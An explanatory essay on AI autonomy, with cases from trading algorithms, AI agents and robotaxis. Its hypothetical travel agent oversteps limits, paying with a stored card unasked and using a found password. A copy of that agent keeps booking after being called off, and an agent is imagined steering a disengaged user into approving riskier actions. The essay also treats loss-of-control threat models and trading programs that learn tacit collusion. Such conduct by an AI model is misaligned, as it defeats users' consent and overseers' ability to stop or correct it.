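# Are current AI systems autonomous enough to pose risks beyond their human operators?

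## What does it mean for an AI system to be autonomous?

The autonomy of a machine is how much it decides and does without a person approving or correcting it. In automation, by contrast, a machine carries out steps that a person has specified in advance. A washing machine running a fixed cycle is automated, while a self-driving car has some autonomy because it decides when to brake and which lane to take. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended autonomy to programs that trade shares, to some weapons and, more recently, to AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each of these systems has an operator, the person or organisation that sets its task, runs it and should be able to stop it. People disagree about whether the dangers of such systems come only from what operators do with them, or whether there are also some dangers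 that operators cannot control.

### Two opposed claims

One side holds that deployed AI systems are tools that pursue goals people set, within limits people set. The strongest form of this claim does not require a person to approve every action. A bank that lets a program trade unattended for a day has still picked the objective, capped the size of the bets and switched the program on. If the program ruins the bank, somebody set the cap too high, tested too little or left it unattended for too long, and the remedy is to change what people do. On this view, the risk comes from how people use the system, as it does with a badly maintained crane.

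The other side holds that learning systems can choose means, and perhaps ends, that nobody chose for them. This independence claim does not require the system to be conscious or malicious. A goal rarely determines the steps towards it. If someone tells a system to raise sales without saying whether it may mislead customers, a system that learned its behaviour from data may mislead them even though nobody programmed, foresaw or wanted this. The bolder half of the claim is that training could give a system aims its developers did not intend, in which case a careful and well-meaning operator might be running a dangerous system without knowing it.

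Everyone in this dispute accepts that people build these systems and turn them on. They disagree about how much those choices determine what the system does later, and so about whether it is still informative to describe the result as something the operator did.

### The engineers' case against full autonomy

Engineers had a version of this argument before current AI agents existed. The firmest statement of the tool claim is probably *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report on drones and other unmanned vehicles by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report defines autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It says that no fully autonomous systems exist, just as no fully autonomous soldiers do, that people supervise every system at some level, and that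 the software embodies limits set by its designers. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that what a program can do depends on the information it has, the time it has to compute and the limits of its algorithms. The report concludes from this that the designers fix how independent the vehicle can be.

The Board stressed the point because its members thought that images of computers "taking uncontrolled action" were discouraging commanders from using helpful machines. They wanted the military to make more use of proven techniques such as automatic landing, navigation between set points and return to base when the radio link fails. The argument is sound for machines of that kind but weaker as a general proof, because information, time and reasoning power also limit people, and nobody concludes that a soldier's instructors determine what the soldier does. A system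 can have limits without its designers knowing where they are, and this becomes more likely the less of the algorithm a person wrote.

A year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the Board's findings and distinguished two meanings of autonomy. It can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A home thermostat has a fair amount of both within its narrow setting. Outdoors in Antarctica, it would lose its self-sufficiency but keep its self-directedness. The early Mars rovers could do more unaided than NASA let them, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they use over-trust for the opposite case, in which a machine has more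 freedom than its competence justifies.

The article also argues that "autonomous system" is a misnomer, since no machine (and no person) performs competently in every situation. That is true, but few people who worry about AI have universal competence in mind. A machine does not have to be good at everything to do something its operator did not want, and trusting it too much can lead to that outcome. The article also cites a rival definition from Michael Luck and colleagues that is more relevant to the independence claim, on which a machine is autonomous if it generates its own goals. A thermostat does not meet this definition, and the argument about ends depends on whether a learning system could.

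### Programs, models and agents

How much people determine a system's behaviour depends on the kind of software. In a hand-written program, programmers set down each rule, and when the program does something odd, an engineer can in principle find the line responsible. Nobody writes the rules of a trained model. Its developers choose the data, the measure of success and the general structure, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well. The developers learn how the model behaves largely by testing it. An AI agent puts such a model in a loop in which the model produces a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the developers' training, the operator's instructions and choice of tools, and whatever the agent encounters along the way, such as the text of a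 web page. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition of "AI agent", even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says that the model directs its own process and use of tools, which implies independence in how it pursues a goal but not in choosing the goal.

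### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision between them. In the form that engineers usually cite, the scale has ten levels:

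1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
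9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The important step is from level five, where the system acts only after a person approves, to level six, where it acts unless a person objects. Engineers say the person is "in the loop" at level five and "on the loop" at level six, watching and able to intervene.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to drop such scales. A mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone may hold its course with nobody steering while a person directs every movement of its camera, so it is near both ends of the scale at once. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it is not always clear which of two arrangements ranks higher. These are good reasons not to plan a military programme around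 levels of autonomy, as the Board had seen the armed services doing. They apply much less to a scale that describes one function in one task, and people have continued to make scales, including for self-driving cars and general intelligence.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. "Operator" here has a narrower meaning than usual: a user who personally steers the work. The paper's example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but booking a trip shows the differences just as well and puts money at stake. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book four days in Lisbon in May for under 1,000 euros.

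As an operator, the user plans the trip and decides what to buy herself. When she opens an airline's site, the agent suggests dates to try, and it summarises the baggage rules if she clicks a button. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts an itinerary, she edits it, and then the agent compares flights while she looks for a hotel. She can see everything it has done and can take over its browser at any time.

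As a consultant, she no longer operates the controls herself. The agent plans and searches for longer stretches and asks about her preferences, such as whether she would leave at dawn to save sixty euros. She can pause it and ask for changes by sending messages. As an approver, she does even less. Before the agent starts, she lists the actions that need her consent, such as logging in to an account or paying, and she hears from it only at those points or when it gets stuck. By then it has already picked the flight and the hotel, and she either approves or refuses the action.

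As an observer, she gets no questions from the agent. It buys the tickets, and if the hotel's site rejects her card, it tries another hotel or another way of paying. She can read a log of what it has done, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent off.

The approver's role gives less protection than it appears to, because people who have approved many sensible requests tend to approve the next one without reading it. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the fourth level and raise the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could exploit it, gradually getting a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

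### Permission and capability

All five versions of the Lisbon trip use the same model, tools and request. They illustrate Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unchecked in the background all day.

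*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, grades each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. It compares this with ordinary organisations, where an employee may be able to do a task and still need approval first. The capability grade limits how much an agent can be permitted to do. Within that limit, permission depends on what could go wrong, whether anybody could undo it and who would answer for it. For example, people can reverse changes that a coding agent commits to a source-control repository, but not commands that an agent has sent to an industrial chemical process.

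Zheng and colleagues also describe how failures change as an agent is permitted more autonomy. When an agent only advises, its errors cause harm through a person's bad decisions. When it acts under supervision, its errors are unwanted actions. When people set only the goals and constraints beforehand, failures come more often from a flawed design or specification, and when the company delegates authority outright, they come from flawed policy. People remain responsible at every level, which is consistent with the tool claim. But the scheme is a procedure for managers, who can ignore its limit on autonomy. An operator in a hurry can still over-trust an agent and give it more freedom than it can handle.

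Treating autonomy as a matter of design also assumes that the agent will behave as designed. Suppose the travel agent must ask before paying, but it finds a stored card number and pays without asking. It was designed for the fourth level but acted at the fifth, and a definition based on what developers intended does not capture the difference. The test that Feng and colleagues propose does not solve this problem. An evaluator would run an agent on a task with no help, then add approvals, then advice and so on, until it reached a passing score. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, which seems closer to a measure of capability than of design. It does not show whether the agent would respect a limit that kept it from finishing the task.

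### Three ways a risk can go beyond operators

People who say an AI system has escaped its operators' control may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Harm may happen faster than the operators can react. A fault could make the travel agent buy forty non-refundable tickets in a minute, before its user notices. She had permitted it to buy tickets and can still switch it off, but the money is already spent. Even plain automation can fail this way, but permitted autonomy adds to the danger because fewer steps need a person's approval. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes the same point about agents. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report says that agents'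 greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

The system may do something that its operators did not authorise. Suppose the travel agent finds the password to the user's company travel account and books through it because the fares are lower. Even if the agent works slowly and in full view, and the user can cancel every booking, it has used a means she never gave it. How much the case proves depends on whether she had forbidden this or had just not thought to mention it.

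The operators may also be unable to stop the system. The user calls off the trip, but a copy of the agent keeps making bookings from a machine she cannot reach. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to somebody and to a level. Here, the user may have lost control of the agent while the company that owns the machine can still shut it down.

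Speed alone does not count against the tool claim, since a crane can also drop its load before anyone can react. The independence claim predicts unauthorised actions that careless instructions do not explain. Being unable to stop the system matters under either claim, because it determines how much harm can follow.

### Loss of control

The gravest outcome is usually called loss of control, but definitions of it differ considerably. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only when one or more general-purpose systems are operating outside anyone's control. Such systems can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody built them for. The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), adds that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", so the newer wording more plainly covers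 cases in which people recover control but suffer severe losses in doing so. A trading program cannot meet this definition, however much damage it does, because it is a narrow system, able to do only one kind of task.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar for loss of control. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025), and that wording does not require the loss to last. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) sets the bar lower still by treating loss of control as a matter of degree, so that a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules technically counts. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people rather than machines, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition,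 people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman level without any machine gaining control of anything. They say that the potential for such cases has existed for a long time. Their definition usefully corrects the idea that only a superintelligence could do this kind of harm, but it is so wide that the answer for current systems would be yes without anyone having to examine them.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has tried to fit the whole range into one scheme. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. A US Senate bill, for instance, would count a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", whether or not anyone had trouble stopping it. They then took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature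 and placed each one by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses to mark out national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
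- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The example that Stix and colleagues give is human extinction.

The scheme's boundaries are meant to be approximate, and it sorts events by outcome, regardless of cause. If an agent slips past its operators' controls and they catch it within the hour, at a cost of a few thousand dollars, that counts as a deviation, as does an ordinary software bug that costs the same. An emergency planner can reasonably treat the two alike, but someone judging the independence claim needs to distinguish them, because the agent's evasion might recur in a more capable system with wider permissions, where an hour would be too long.

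## Do people still direct trading algorithms?

Computer programs place most of the orders on the large US exchanges, and nobody approves those orders one at a time. People choose what a program trades, write or buy its rules, and set its limits. Two well-documented accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show how much harm such programs can do while following their rules exactly. Newer programs learn their rules from profit and loss, which makes it harder to say that a person directs them.

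### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost about 1,000 points, and no news explained the fall. The usual account comes from the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets.

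At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its traders set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the firm's only earlier sale of that size, which combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, took more than five hours.

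Tying sales to volume is usually sensible, because high volume tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to each other. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program counted all of this as volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program following a 9% rule sells 1,800 in the next one. If the same contracts then change hands three times as often, it sells 5,400, although nobody new wants to buy.

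Meanwhile the real buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech about the SEC's side of the inquiry, reports that standing offers to buy the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow during most of this, so a trader who watched only that gap would have seen little wrong.

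At 2:45:28, sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the gap between buying and selling prices jumped from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points, which triggered an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price started rising, and by 2:55 it was back to its level before the plunge.

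The strangest prices came after the pause, in individual shares. Many trading firms withdrew because rapid price moves triggered limits that stopped their programs, and their staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. With hardly any serious buyers left, some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a penny that firms had never expected to honour. Shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

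### Who caused the crash?

The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Berman added that the program sold half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. The staff therefore argue that the order changed how other programs behaved a few minutes later, and did not only push the price down with each sale. High-frequency programs became net sellers in the 15 minutes before the low. Berman thought that they had followed the price down without starting the fall.

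In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders with no intention of letting them trade, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) rebuilt the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond to check whether he could have caused the fall. They found that his alleged orders were far from the current price, where imbalances have almost no effect on later prices. They considered it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash and found the staff's explanation consistent with the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

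Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data system began to label those trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately after that. The pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and nobody outside the trading firms has the specifications of the programs running that day.

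The claim that trading algorithms are tools directed by people fits the origin of the crash. A person chose a setting with no price floor, though a more careful setting had worked at the same firm before. The claim fits what followed less well, because each firm directed its own program but nobody directed how the programs acted together. Berman asked whether any but the most sophisticated firms could still monitor their own dealings with the market. The SEC took about three months to assemble the data on the share markets.

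### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The accident at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, involved a single firm. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight describes what went wrong. Knight's engineers had written new code for the system that sent out customers' orders. To switch it on, they reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

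When the market opened, orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which was designed to send small orders until they added up to the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that was meant to stop it, so it kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

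Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but they did not treat such messages as alerts. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

Knight's engineers had forty-five minutes, which was enough time to act, and they tried to fix the problem. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. They were on the loop, but they had misunderstood the fault. Every cause in the SEC's order is a human mistake, and the program only followed instructions that people had written. The tool claim easily explains this case as automation going wrong at high speed.

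### Programs that learn to trade

The explanation is harder to apply when nobody writes the trading rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to prefer the actions that have paid well. Q-learning is one of the simplest forms. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. The entry Q(s, x) is its estimate of all the profit to come if it takes action x in situation s and makes the best available choices afterwards. After each trade it updates one entry:

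new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the next situation, and "max" is the highest entry in that situation's row. ρ, between 0 and 1, makes later profits count for less than present ones. α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts relative to all earlier experience.

Suppose ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.01, prices were calm in the last period, and "buy cautiously" and "buy heavily" both have an entry of 20. The program buys heavily and makes a profit of 2, but the price jumps, and the best entry for the situation "the price has just jumped" is only 16. The new entry for buying heavily is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (2 + 0.95 × 16), which is 19.972. If the program had instead bought cautiously, made a profit of 1 and left prices calm, the new entry for buying cautiously would have been 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 × 20),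 which is exactly 20. Buying heavily ends up with the lower entry even though it earns twice as much in that period. The next time prices are calm, the program will buy cautiously unless it is exploring, which means picking an action at random. It explores nearly all the time at first and hardly ever by the end.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put programs of this kind, with these values of ρ and α, into a simulated market. The main version has two programs, and both know what a short-lived contract will pay out. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the payout. Another group of investors ignores news about the payout and buys more whenever the price drops below its usual level. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of trades, sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and noise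 traders.

The two programs can both earn more by buying less, because each purchase raises the price that both pay. Suppose the contract is worth 12 cents more than its usual price and every unit bought raises the price by a cent. If the programs compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 cents and each makes 4 × 4 = 16 cents. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 cents and each makes 3 × 6 = 18 cents. But if one buys 3 and the other buys 4, the one that buys 4 makes 20 cents and the other makes 15. Each program therefore earns more when the other buys less, but in the short run it also earns more by buying 4 units itself.

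Human traders in this position might make a deal, but the programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times. Each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took from about 20 million to about 50 billion periods. With little random trading in the market, the programs ended up about three quarters of the way from competitive profits to those of a perfect cartel. This put their profits about 10% above the competitive level, while in the example with the 12 cents even a perfect cartel earns only an eighth more than two competitors do.

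### Two routes to the same profits

In quiet markets, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. Each could see the last period's price, and when that price was further from normal than restrained trading would produce, both traded aggressively in the next period, which cut the profits of both. To show this, Dou and colleagues waited until the learning had finished, then forced one program to trade too heavily for a single period. It made extra money while the other lost, and in the following period both traded heavily and both lost. The researchers also disturbed the price with random orders of different sizes. The programs ignored a tiny disturbance and responded about equally strongly to all the larger ones, as if following a threshold. When the researchers removed the last period's price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero.

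The programs can do this without any concept of a rival. In the table, "the price has just jumped" is just a situation in which heavy trading scores best and later profits are poor, so avoiding it has the same effect as fearing retaliation.

In markets with a great deal of random trading, the price carries too little information for punishment to work, yet profits still ended up above the competitive level because of a bias in how the programs learned. When a large order coincides with bad luck, it makes a large loss, so the program gives it a very low score and stops using it. The program then rarely gathers the experience that would correct the score. When a large order happens to do well, the program keeps using it, and later results correct the score. Large orders have the most variable results, so they are the ones that drop out. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which is profitable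 when the other does the same. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily in this kind of market, the other did not react. They call the punishing behavior "artificial intelligence" and the cautious behavior "artificial stupidity".

### Can there be collusion without agreement?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". It means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, but Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown asked how anyone can have a secret agreement without an agreement.

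Legally, he has a good case. The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* notes that current US antitrust law bans only explicit agreements between firms. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Economists have long studied cartels that hold together without communicating, and the punishment that the programs learned closely resembles the one in a 1984 model of such cartels.

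Brown's objection is weak against the punishing programs, because their restraint depends on how each responds to the other's past trades. Deleting the price removed the profits, which would not have happened if the programs had been cautious only by habit. His objection is much stronger against the timid programs. Each underrates large orders because of its own unlucky results, and neither responds to the other, so "shared error" would describe their behavior much better than "collusion."

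In the dispute about autonomy, who chose the behaviour matters more than what it is called. The programs' designers chose profit as the goal, Q-learning as the method and the last price as an input, but nobody chose restraint or punishment. This supports the first half of the independence claim, that a learning system can find means nobody picked for it. It doesn't support the bolder half, because the programs kept the goal they were given. It is also not a clear case of specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but in a way its author did not want, because an owner who asked for profit may be delighted. The other investors lose, as does anyone who relies on accurate prices. An owner who wanted to prevent the punishing behaviour could remove the last price from the inputs, but would make less profit.

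How far these results carry over to real markets is uncertain. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Both programs used the same method with the same settings, and they practiced for billions of rounds against an unchanging market, which is not possible on an exchange. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank conference, acknowledged that data for studying the question in real markets are hard to get. He also described newer simulations with the same co-authors, in which programs that plan ahead learned to buy together, inflate a bubble and then sell together, causing something like a crash. But he also reported early theoretical work suggesting that human traders may still have an advantage over such programs in many cases.

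### How far AI had got in trading by 2026

Reinforcement learning is already used in real markets in a limited way. The SEC has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses it. AI agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, have made less progress in trading itself. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a committee of the British Parliament that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole. She also warned that the risk could grow quickly, because firms intend to use more of these kinds of AI (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

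Firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, "rather than for fully autonomous trading", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). Such systems are hard to predict, and they are hard to test and set bounds on when markets keep changing. The Bank expects that firms may rely on them more directly if the systems begin to beat older models in tests.

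The Bank's main worry about agentic trading is herding. If many firms use agents that respond alike to the same news, the agents may all sell at once and deepen a fall, even without collusion or learned punishment. The Bank is studying this with Germany's central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In their Project Logos, agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers want to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding. By July 2026 the Bank had described the aims of this work but no results, so the fear of herding among AI agents was reasonable, but the size of the risk had not been measured.

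In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Portugal in June 2026, Breeden (2026) went further than she had in April. She said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. She was speaking of agents that shop and pay for people as well as agents that trade. Seers (2026), reporting the speech, called it a potential shift after years in which the Bank of England had insisted that existing rules were enough.

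In trading, people had stopped approving every order by 2010, when 27,000 contracts changed hands in fourteen seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. People still choose the strategy, test it and set its limits. Breeden expects agents that devise trading strategies as well as carry them out, and such agents would begin to take over this work too. That would be a larger change than the loss of human approval for individual trades, and on the Bank's evidence it had hardly begun by the middle of 2026.

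### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Since people cannot approve each trade, exchanges rely on automatic circuit breakers, which halt or restrict trading when a price moves too far or too fast. The five-second pause in the E-mini was one example. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes a similar safeguard. On the same exchange, a product is taken out of normal trading when its price moves too quickly.

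After the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial of pauses in individual shares, triggered when a share moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Trading paused in about a dozen stocks during the first few months. Exchanges have since replaced these pauses with moving price bands, which block trades outside a permitted range and trigger a pause if the price stays at the edge of that range. For the market as a whole, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), some stock-index futures have matching limits, with a tighter one of 5% overnight. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined the four market-wide halts of March 2020, which came as the pandemic spread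 and were not caused by a runaway program. A circuit breaker responds to the price whatever the cause, so nobody has to diagnose the fault before trading stops.

That is also its weakness against an accident like Knight's. Knight ran up its losses across 154 stocks without triggering a market-wide halt, because the market as a whole was fine. Stopping one faulty program takes a kill switch, a control that cuts off a particular program or firm and cancels its waiting orders. European rules already require algorithmic trading firms to have one. In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of broader guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested that the Bank explore this in its simulations, but has not proposed a rule.

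The events of 2010 give some reason to be careful with kill switches. The firms that withdrew that afternoon were in effect using their own, each at a different moment, and their withdrawal produced the one-cent trades. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody can see properly. Switching off every AI trader at once might also remove the buyers that a falling market needs, unless everyone else paused too.

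Neither kind of stop would catch the behaviour that Dou and colleagues simulated. Programs that hold back cause no sudden fall, and other investors do slightly worse on each trade. As Goldstein pointed out, investigators look for human cartels by searching for communication or shared intent, and they would find neither here. Deleting the last price made the profits vanish, which exposed the punishment, but only someone with access to the programs can run that experiment.

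## Do people still direct self-driving cars?

A robotaxi adjusts its speed and position many times a minute without anyone's approval. People decide which streets it may use, a passenger usually decides where it goes, and remote staff respond when it signals for help. In other cars, a person does much more of the driving.

### The levels of driving automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines the industry's standard scale. Its six levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation.

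| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver | The driver is already driving | Lane-departure warning |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | The driver | The driver, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment | GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise |
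| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks | Very few cars |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system | The system, by stopping somewhere safe | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system | The system | None yet |

Most of the driving automation that people can buy is Level 2, where the person remains the driver even when the car is steering. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is also Level 2, despite its name, because it needs constant supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising such a system is monotonous, that drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

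The levels describe a feature of a car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. They also describe the role the design gives the person, whatever the person actually does. A Level 2 car whose driver has fallen asleep is still a Level 2 car, even though nobody is supervising it. Definitions of an AI agent's autonomy that rest on its developers' intentions have the same weakness.

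### Where a robotaxi may drive

A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. In California, regulators also have to approve the area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already agreed to let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, run driverless cars in more of the state. Waymo then applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decided on the application in August 2026 in a letter that covers Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and a new type of vehicle (CPUC, 2026).

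The approved area spans 18 counties, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), but Waymo said it would move into the new territory gradually. A company can also shrink the domain, as Waymo did in 2026 when it took its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July.

Waymo's service has still grown quickly. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in six US cities. By September it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. In October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

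People therefore still decide where these cars go, but setting a boundary does not limit what the cars can encounter inside it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations "they have no script to handle". Some of these situations are referred to a person.

### What the car asks and what staff can command

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff give information and advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human trucker. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar answers.

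Waymo's letter has the most detail. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a centre in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The question may be whether the cabin is empty or clean, or which way to go round an obstacle. An agent replies within seconds and then takes a question from another car. The first car keeps driving while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the situation before the agent answers.

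The car can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a human agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. This reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, because a person may propose the action and the machine decides whether it is safe.

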